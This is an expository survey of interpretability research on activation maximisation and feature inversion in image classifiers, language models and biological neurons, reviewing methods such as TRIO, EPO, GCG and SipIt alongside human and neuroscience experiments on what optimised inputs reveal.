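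*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from a classifier's scores for all the classes, using a more powerful generator based on BigGAN. If the classifier was trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, a viewer might briefly mistake the reconstruction for the original photograph. But a BigGAN learns to make realistic images, so it can produce sharp detail where a squared-error decoder would leave a blur, and sharpness no longer shows how certain the detail is. A thousand class scores can't determine every pixel of a photograph, so the generator must have supplied much of the detail.

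### Building networks with exact preimages

Instead of inverting an existing network, one can design a new one that is easy to invert. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose a network called TRIO with the output

F(x) = min_r [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))].

Each component r has a centre, and dᵣ(x) is the distance from that centre to x, which can weight some directions more than others. The function φᵣ starts at 0 and always increases with distance, so it is easy to find the distance at which it reaches a given value, even when φᵣ is a neural network.

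Hess and Feuerriegel use "preimage" for all the inputs whose output is at most some level g, and not only those that produce g exactly. In TRIO this set is always a union of ellipsoids, one around each active centre. For example, if

F(x) = min((x + 1)², (x − 1)²),

then the inputs with F(x) ≤ 0.25 are exactly those from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. No search is needed, and no part of the set can be missed.

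On a standard test function with two inputs, TRIO took 0.01 seconds to compute sets that overlapped the true ones by 96%. PREMAP2, which approximates the preimages of an ordinary network after training, took 228 seconds and reached 80%. In a test on a simulated power grid, TRIO found safe settings for five generators within milliseconds.

These results do not extend to image classifiers. TRIO's preimages are exact for TRIO, so they can't show what a unit in an existing ResNet responds to. TRIO would also be difficult to scale up to images. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes 2ᵈ times as many components, which is 32 times as many for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ times as many for a 784-pixel digit image. The bound is a worst case, and real images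 have a lot of structure that might reduce the number needed, but no experiment has tested this.

### Checking what the prior added

A strong prior can supply structure that the unit does not encode, as the colours from greyscale features show. Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator for this problem by training three new CaffeNet networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered images had their quarters shuffled for one network, their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third.

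They then ran the same search with the same generator on both groups of class units. The ordinary units gave coherent objects with realistic colours. The altered units gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so these differences must have come from the units.

This shows that the generator does not override large differences between units, but it could still add smaller details to every unit's image. The experiment also used networks with the same design as the one the generator had learned to invert, and Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye.

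A more direct control is to make the network unable to detect the property in question. To test colour, one can convert every image to greyscale just before it enters the network, so that no unit can respond to colour, and then repeat the search with the same prior, starting points and settings. If the search still produces green grass, the green came from the prior, so green grass in the original picture is not evidence that the unit responds to green.

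The same idea works for the arrangement of parts. At each step, one can cut the generated image into large tiles and shuffle them at random before passing them to the network. The average activation then doesn't depend on the tiles' original positions. If the search still produces a complete dog with its head and legs in the right places, the prior is enough to explain that arrangement. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the tiles, which may excite the unit, so several tile sizes are worth trying.

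A detail that appears in the control may still matter to the original unit, because the prior and the unit could both favour it. To check, one can change only that detail in the original picture, such as by turning the green grass grey, and measure the unit's activation again in the unmodified network. If the activation barely changes under several such edits, the detail probably came from the prior.

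## Does the problem carry over to language models?

A search on an image can follow the gradient because each pixel can change by any small amount. Text can't change this gradually, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers then process. One can compute a gradient for an embedding, but a small step along it produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token.

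A researcher can search for the best vector and then convert it into a token, or search only among tokens. The first often gives a misleading token. The second can find text that strongly activates a chosen unit, but the search often gets stuck. Feature inversion is easier in one respect, because the model's responses at every position can be enough to recover the exact text.

### The nearest token can be a bad one

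Suppose each embedding has two numbers, a and b, and a unit has the response f = 10 − a² − 25b². The best vector is (0, 0), with a response of 10. The vocabulary has four tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the best vector | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0.6) | 0.60 | 1 |
| sun | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 | 5 |
| fish | (1, −0.4) | 1.08 | 5 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 6 |

The nearest token, "cat", has the lowest response, and the farthest, "dog", has the highest, because the response falls much faster along b than along a, while distance weights both directions equally. The search found an optimal vector, but that optimum is unrepresentative because the model never receives the vector in use. Converting it to "cat" then gives a worse token than was available.

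Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured this gap in BERT, an early language model, in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). For each of 924 neurons (units), they ran gradient ascent without a prior, letting the input be any vector in place of a single word. They also tried every word in the vocabulary on the same neurons. On average, the optimised vectors produced an activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best words.

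The optimised vectors hardly resembled words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, partly because the best word produces only 3% of the highest possible activation. But that maximum comes from a vector BERT never receives, so the low percentage doesn't show that the word describes the neuron badly. They acknowledge that such vectors may be like the noise patterns that unpenalised image searches produce. A neuron might also respond to phrases, which a one-word input cannot reveal.

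The method worked better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation by any word, and maximised their average activation. The word closest to the resulting vector was never the intended one with 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases with 250. Exciting many neurons at once is closer to inversion, and it makes the search less likely to end at a vector unlike any word.

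### Letting the gradient propose swaps

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, keeps a real token at every position. It uses the gradient to guess which swaps would help, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the predicted gain is

∇f(e) · (e′ − e).

In the toy example, the gradient at "sun" is (−2, −20), which gives these predictions:

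| Swap "sun" for | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| fish | 16 | 0 |
| dog | 6 | 1 |
| cat | −2 | −4 |

The response rises steeply as b falls from 0.4, so the gradient predicts that "fish" is the better swap, but "fish" overshoots the peak and doesn't increase the response. Running the model on both "fish" and "dog" shows that "dog" is better. A real search has perhaps a dozen positions and tens of thousands of candidates for each. It can test only a few of these swaps, so poor predictions can make it miss good ones.

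GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty that plays the part of an image prior. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), looks for the prompt t that maximises

f(t) − λH(t),

where H(t) is the average of −log p over the tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/40, H would be about 3.7, which is the average for 12-token stretches of ordinary text in their data.

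Nobody knows in advance how much fluency to demand, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with a different value of λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy with one of the 512 that the gradient ranks highest at that position. It then runs the model on all 256 copies and keeps the best one for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which temporarily worsens the results but helps the search explore.

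The choice of λ can change which of two prompts for the same neuron scores higher. One has an activation of 10.16 and an H of 8.16, and the other, which is more fluent, has an activation of 7.34 and an H of 3.48. The first scores higher only when λ is below about 0.6.

### Single neurons

That neuron is in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. Its strongest prompts contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Some combined several of these phrases, which raised the activation further. Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts with the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text. At an H of about 4, EPO's prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than those examples did.

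But the search was unreliable. Across 60 runs from random prompts, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The run that ended at 2.4 had clearly failed, since another run with the same settings reached 10.2. Among prompts with an H below 5, the best activation varied from 0 to 8.6. The failed runs could also have misled a reader, because many unrelated prompts activate this neuron at levels up to 5. The neuron responds mainly to phrases about examples only above that level.

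Thompson and colleagues attribute the variation to local optima, which are prompts that no single-token swap improves even though a better prompt exists. Words made of two tokens are a common cause. Replacing one token leaves half of the old word next to half of the new one, which makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation. Replacing both tokens together could improve fluency and activation, but EPO changes one token at a time.

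Finding text that strongly activates a feature does not always reveal what the feature represents. For a neuron in the third layer, EPO found higher activations than the text collection did, but Thompson and colleagues could not tell what its prompts had in common. EPO's advantage over ordinary text also depends on how fluent its prompts must be. In a test on random directions in seven layers, it beat the best match in 100 million tokens when any text was allowed, but the text collection did slightly better when H was limited to 6.

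### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so later work has mostly targeted features found by sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's response by combining a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 such features from two model families, counting only prompts with an H between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text. EPO's prompts activated 95% of the features more strongly than the best examples from a text collection did. They also beat prompts from the language model GPT-4o, which had seen those examples and a description of the feature, on 97% of the features. These figures don't measure how large EPO's advantage was.

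Some of the prompts corrected existing descriptions. One feature's dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature, whose description was misleading, responded mostly to the number "1".

Graham and colleagues also tried changing more than one token at a time. In one variant, EPO periodically keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a few random ones, and another language model rewrites the rest. This variant reached a lower activation than plain EPO on 37% of the features but a higher one on 60%, so plain EPO had not found the highest possible activation on at least 60% of them.

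Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) examined the search itself in *ADAPT*, using 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. They found that swaps the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top of the ranking. The gradient also systematically underestimated the benefit of some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

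They then ran GCG three times from the same prompt on 50 features chosen to include many hard ones. The median gap between the best and worst result was 20% of the highest activation in a text collection. The runs differed only in which swaps GCG sampled, so with text, even searches that start from the same prompt can end at quite different activations.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds several prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the most activating results. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps proposed by the language model, and prevents one early success from replacing all the other prompts. ADAPT beat GCG on 70% of the features and EPO on 79%. GCG beat EPO on 63%, whereas EPO had beaten GCG on 92% in Graham and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring and let GCG improve six prompts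 independently.

In these experiments, stronger fluency penalties lowered GCG's activations, and a moderate one left the prompts about as easy to interpret as before. Three people rated how clearly each prompt showed the feature's known pattern. For GCG, the ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), whereas Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation in the image generator experiments. Many of the low ratings probably come from searches that never found the pattern. The raters also saw a description of the feature and its dataset examples, so the result does not show that they could have worked out the pattern from the prompt alone.

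### Different prompts give different hidden states

Feature inversion for text targets the hidden state, the list of numbers a layer computes at each position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at their last position. The theorem covers models in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps of limited size.

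The functions inside the model must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, as θ² − θ is zero only at 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all pairs at once, and training almost never moves the weights into the zero-volume set.

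This argument doesn't hold for ReLUs. For a weight θ, the inputs 1 and 2 give the outputs ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), which are both 0 whenever θ is negative. Many language models use smooth activation functions instead.

The theorem does not specify how far apart the hidden states are. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), a single-author preprint, found none at full precision or when the hidden states were rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. For the pairs hardest to separate, the distance per changed token also shrank as prompts grew longer.

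An output corresponds to a unique input only among real prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an arbitrary input vector can give nearly the same output as a prompt it doesn't resemble.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts, needs the hidden state at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces the state. It then keeps that token and tries tokens for the second position, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, this takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

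The gradient only determines which tokens SipIt tries first. A bad guess slows the search, but SipIt cannot get stuck because it can try every token in the vocabulary. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3,900 seconds when trying tokens in random order. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method designed to find approximate prompts, recovered nothing.

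The hidden states overlap heavily, since the last one depends on every token, but each state adds only one unknown token to those already solved. This makes the problem almost as easy to divide as inverting an image layer whose patches don't overlap. When image units share pixels, each response still depends on many pixels, so there is no single pixel to solve first. Even a 7×7 greyscale patch with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹¹⁸ possible values, which is too many to try.

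A continuous search can still fail when the answer is unique. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also worked through GPT-2's positions in order, but they optimised a free vector at each one and then tested the tokens nearest to it. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and increasing the candidates to 10,000 as well raised it to 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

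These failures are easy to detect because a wrong token leaves a clear error that grows at later positions, while a correct one reproduces the target almost exactly. By the end of a prompt, the total error was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them and was at least 27 times as fast.

### A unique prompt does not explain a feature

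SipIt uses hundreds of numbers at every position to recover a prompt, whereas activation maximisation tries to increase a single number. A prompt containing "for example" and one containing "i.e." have different hidden states, but both strongly activate the same Pythia neuron. Recovering either prompt from its hidden states would not show that the other also activates the neuron, or that a combination of the two activates it more.

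As with images, only inversion has a recorded response to match. A match therefore confirms that SipIt has found the right token, but EPO has no equivalent test for whether a better prompt exists.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when an inversion method fails, the cause is not missing information. This holds for the models their theorem covers, but the information can still be hard to find. In theory, the last position's hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, yet they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. The fact that each prompt has a unique hidden state also doesn't show that the model uses everything it preserves, because two hidden states can differ by too little to affect any feature and still identify different prompts.

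## If the search succeeds, does the image show what the unit does?

Even if a perfect optimiser found the input that activates a unit most, a researcher would still want to know how the unit responds to other inputs, because almost everything the network processes in ordinary use lies far from that maximum. Theory and experiments suggest that this input is informative about only a narrow range of the unit's responses. It helps people recognise the photographs that activate the unit most, but is little help with photographs that activate it slightly less.

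### What the extremes of a function reveal

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) analyse how much a perfect optimiser would help a user predict a unit's output. They treat the unit as a function f whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The user is given the lowest and highest values of f, with one input that produces each, and must predict f(x) for a new input x by any method.

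Since f(x) lies between the lowest and highest values, guessing the midpoint is off by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every unit and every prediction method, some unit with the same four facts has an input where the prediction is off by at least half the range.

Two made-up units show why. Let x be the share of a dog's face that is visible in the image, and let

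f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

| Visible share of the face | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit responds only when an image shows more than half the face, while the second responds fully to half a face. The user could see the same two results for both units: an image without a face gives 0, and an image of the whole face gives 1. Half a face gives 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, and any other guess is wrong by more for one of them. The user cannot tell from these results whether a unit's response to half a face is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

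Restarting the search from different images would reveal part of the difference, because f₂ is at its maximum for every x from 0.5 to 1 and its searches would end at different images. But giving the flat parts a slight slope removes this evidence, as it did for the imperfect complex cell. If f₁ rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first half and f₂ rises from 0.99 to 1 over the second, gradient ascent reaches the whole face from every start for both units.

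Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very specific. Neither example function ever decreases, and both consist of straight pieces, so knowing either property does not distinguish them. Knowing that f is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, rules out f₂. But f₁ and the straight line f(x) = x both remain possible, so the response to half a face could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Convexity helps less closer to the maximum. At x = 0.9, the response could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

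A limit on how steeply f can change is more useful if the limit is tight. The slopes of f₁ and f₂ never exceed 2. A limit of 1.5 would put the response to half a face between 0.25 and 0.75. With a limit of 1, the function would have to be the straight line, and the user could predict every value exactly.

Even a linear unit can be unpredictable when it has more than one input. Take two pixels a and b with values between 0 and 1, and the units

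g₁ = 0.9a − 0.1b + 0.1 and g₂ = 0.1a − 0.9b + 0.9.

Both g₁ and g₂ reach their minimum of 0 at a = 0, b = 1 and their maximum of 1 at a = 1, b = 0. Yet g₁ depends mainly on the first pixel and g₂ on the second, so an all-white image (a = b = 1) gives 0.9 for g₁ and only 0.1 for g₂. The best image doesn't show this difference because both pixels are at their limits, however much each one matters.

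The problem goes away for linear units if the search instead fixes the norm of the image and lets pixels be negative. The best image is then a scaled copy of the unit's weights, as for a first-layer filter, and points along (0.9, −0.1) for g₁ and (0.1, −0.9) for g₂. Geirhos and colleagues agree that adding a penalty to the search could make linear units predictable. But most units deeper in a network are not linear, so no simple rule like this connects their best image to their other responses.

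These theorems describe the worst case. Every unit has a misleading counterpart, but training might rarely produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often this happens. The theorems also measure a prediction by its largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise and never occur in practice.

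Like synthetic images, the few photographs that activate a unit most do not determine how it responds to other images, so the theory gives no reason to replace synthetic images with photographs. Deciding which kind of image is the better guide to what the unit does requires experiments on trained networks.

### Do synthetic images and photographs activate the same units?

If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, such as units that respond to paws or fur. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. For each of ten random classes, they made ten synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

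They then compared pairs of images in every layer, using the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. This is high when the units that respond strongly to one image also respond strongly to the other. Two photographs of the same class provided an upper reference point, and two photographs of different classes a lower one. (Comparing all the photographs in the validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.) With s for the average correlation, the score for synthetic images is

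(s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.35 between synthetic images and photographs of their class. The score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25. A score of 1 means that a synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

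The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Low scores in the earliest layers may not matter, because a useful synthetic image could have different edges and colours from a photograph. Low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects.

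An ordinary change of dataset cannot explain the low scores of synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the reference points with two other collections of photographs: new images of the same classes, on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and images containing only objects outside the 1,000 classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. However, synthetic images may differ from the network's training data far more than these collections do, and that difference could still explain the low scores.

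Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. They also built networks that classify photographs almost exactly as before but whose synthetic images show arbitrary pictures. This proves that synthetic images can be completely unrelated to how a network processes photographs.

For ordinary networks, the evidence is less conclusive because the correlation includes every unit in a layer, whether or not it affects the class. Suppose only 20 of a layer's 1,000 units matter for recognising cats. A synthetic image could excite exactly those 20 and still score near 0 because the other 980 respond differently. A high score in a late layer also does not show that the activations arose in the same way. Weighting each unit by its effect on the class score could improve the test.

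Photographs that activate a unit strongly would pass this test almost automatically, because the network processes them like other photographs. Passing would not show that they explain the unit. The test also covered only class units, so it does not show how synthetic images for hidden units would perform.

### Can people predict activations from the images?

A more direct test is to show people the images and ask them to predict how the unit responds to new ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for channels throughout Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other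 from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

Participants saw either synthetic images or photographs as the reference, or saw both in separate trials. Guessing would give 50%, and participants without reference images scored close to that. The margins are two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
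| First (10 people) | Nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second (23 people) | Nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second (23 people) | One strong | about 65% | about 73% |

Synthetic images contained useful information, but photographs were better in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. People who worked with such networks did no better than other participants. Using random channels instead of ones hand-picked for their clear images made no significant difference, so the results do not depend on an unlucky choice of channels.

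One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants had to judge other photographs, which activated the unit either very strongly or very weakly. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly about how units respond to natural inputs. This is a good reason to test with photographs, but the task did not require participants to separate what excites a unit from what usually accompanies it, which synthetic images are supposed to help with. For example, someone who sees only photographs may be unable to tell whether a dog's eyes or its whole face excites the unit.

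Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that did require this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that a unit responded to eyes should choose the copy with visible eyes.

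Online participants answered correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic images as a reference. They scored between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without reference images, they scored 60%. The only significant differences were between having no reference images and having some. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%.

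Synthetic images thus lost their advantage over photographs in the task that should have favoured them. Careless answers probably don't explain this, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. But a large square removes features crudely, since it may cover half the face along with an eye. A finer edit, such as changing only the eyes, might reveal a difference that this experiment missed.

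In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), from the same research group, later tested whether newer networks are easier to understand. They used the easy task with two extreme photographs and collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet to vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million images. In every network, participants scored around 80% with photographs as a reference and less with synthetic images. Synthetic images from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes were more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet50, but still far less helpful than photographs for the same network.

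They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They took the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile, where about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more, instead of from the most extreme photographs. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. The units' activations had a single broad peak that tapered off smoothly, with no obvious gap between the extreme photographs and the slightly weaker ones that would suggest a different kind of response.

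This drop is the clearest evidence that an image made to maximize a unit's activation describes only the top of the unit's range. It also limits what we can conclude from the earlier scores, because a person who gets 82% of the extreme cases right may still be unable to predict the unit's response to a typical photograph.

Search failure is unlikely to be the main reason for these results. For the comparison of nine networks, the researchers chose the number of steps so that the synthetic images activated their units comparably well. Geirhos and colleagues observe that such images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The searches may still have stopped below the true maximum, but an image that activated the unit even more strongly would probably be less like the photographs whose activations people had to predict.

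The experiments are compatible with the theorems. People assume that a unit behaves with some regularity, for instance that it responds similarly to images with similar content, and this seems to hold well enough for many trained units. The theorems imply only that no such assumption is safe for every unit. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether people will guess correctly about a particular unit.

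Their theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and they found some support for this in the human scores for 84 Inception-V1 units. They started searches from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher human scores (rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score), but the correlation weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, had no clear relation to the scores. They call the evidence preliminary.

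All these human experiments used the method from *Feature Visualization* or close variants of it, so newer methods might do better. The ratings Zhou and colleagues collected for their diffusion images do not settle whether they do, because people can agree on what a set of images shows without being able to predict the unit's activations from those images.

### Do optimised images excite living neurons?

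Neuroscientists use the same kind of search to find images that excite cells in the brain. They cannot compute a gradient through a living neuron, so they train a network to predict the neuron's responses and then search for an image that excites the network. The result is only a prediction until someone shows the image to the animal. For example, the TRIBE v2 face image's fourfold lead over a photograph comes from a model's predictions, not from measurements in a brain.

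An inception loop experiment includes this last step. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes visual input. They trained convolutional networks on the recordings, used the networks to synthesise new images, and showed the mice those images while recording the same neurons.

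Showing the image to a real neuron is a stricter test than measuring an activation in an artificial network. When a search maximises a unit in ResNet18, the score comes from the unit the researcher wants to understand. For a neuron, the score comes from a network fitted to it. That network can mispredict the neuron's responses, and the search may exploit the error, producing an image that excites the network but not the neuron. If the neuron responds as predicted, the image contains something that excites it.

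The same work provides another kind of evidence that synthetic images can reveal real properties of neurons. The researchers adapted their method to a dataset that records both the activity of neurons and the wiring between them. They found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation in their exciting images than did the neurons that sent them signals. Neurons that tolerated less variation also formed more connections. Because the method estimates this tolerance from visual responses, its link with the wiring suggests that the estimate reflects a property of the neurons and not just of the fitted network.

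However, a strong response would confirm only that the image excites the cell. Suppose two neurons behaved like f₁ and f₂. A whole dog's face would drive both to their maximum, so a researcher could not tell from those responses that one cell ignores half a face and the other responds to it fully. A strong response is enough for someone who only wants to activate a neuron, but explaining the neuron also requires measuring its responses to weaker images, such as half a face.

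### A cell that no single image can summarise

Some cells in the retina show that a single best image can mislead. Researchers traditionally classify ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, by whether they respond to increases in light (ON), decreases (OFF) or both. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2022) tested whether cells keep these preferences when they respond to natural images.

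Researchers flashed photographs onto retinas from mice and axolotls (a kind of salamander), adding a different faint checkerboard pattern each time. For each photograph, they averaged the patterns, giving more weight to those that made a given retinal cell fire more. This average estimates the gradient of the cell's response at that photograph, the same quantity an input search follows.

In about 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells, brightening the photograph in the cell's receptive field increased firing for some photographs, while darkening it increased firing for others. The true share may be higher, because Goldin and colleagues tested only four to eight photographs per experiment. When they tried 2,910 photographs on a network fitted to the cells, it predicted this reversal in over half of the modelled cells.

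They explain most of this behaviour by local contrast: the average squared difference between the pixels in the centre of the receptive field and a fixed grey. For a single pixel x, with black at 0, white at 1 and the grey at 0.45, such a cell would compute

f(x) = (x − 0.45)².

White gives a response of about 0.30 and black about 0.20, so a perfect optimiser correctly returns white. But darkening any pixel that is already darker than the grey also raises the response. At x = 0.3, for example, the gradient is −0.3. A researcher who saw only the white image might miss this and conclude that the cell responds to light. Restarts would help here, because searches from dark pixels end at black. With many pixels, though, they would end at random mixtures of black and white, and a researcher would find it harder to guess from these that the cell measures contrast.

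Three further results support the explanation. When Goldin and colleagues showed negatives of the photographs, with black and white exchanged, 57% of the reversing cells reliably changed their preference. They also used a drug to block the pathway that carries ON signals to the ganglion cells. Only 4% of the measured preferences for light survived, compared with 26% of those for dark. Many preferences for dark also disappeared because cells lose sensitivity during long recordings. Finally, the simple contrast formula accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the responses that the fitted network predicted for reversing cells. The formula matched the recorded responses less well, especially in axolotls, so contrast is probably not the only factor.

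Goldin and colleagues conclude that a single most exciting stimulus cannot summarise how a neuron processes a scene. Their results do not count against gradients, because the fitted network's gradients resembled the measured ones closely enough to predict many of the reversals, even though the network was trained only on photographs without checkerboards. The researchers learned from the gradients by comparing them at many photographs instead of following one to a distant maximum. One could compare gradients in this way for a unit in an image classifier.

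A correct description of what a cell or brain region prefers can still leave its function unclear. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from scratch to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. They studied four regions, including the fusiform face area and a region that responds to written words. Although the networks received no labels, many of their units learned to detect the category that the region was already known for. In the network for the face area, the best match was "heads".

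They then trained new networks without any images of the preferred category, so the network for the face area was trained without faces. The units mostly kept their preference. Khosla and Wehbe infer that the regions respond to general visual patterns that are especially common in their preferred category, and do not need machinery specific to it. The evidence comes from fitted networks, so this may not hold for the regions themselves. But it means that an optimised image of a face could show exactly what excites the face area most, while the area's responses to clocks, fruit and other objects reveal more about the patterns it detects.
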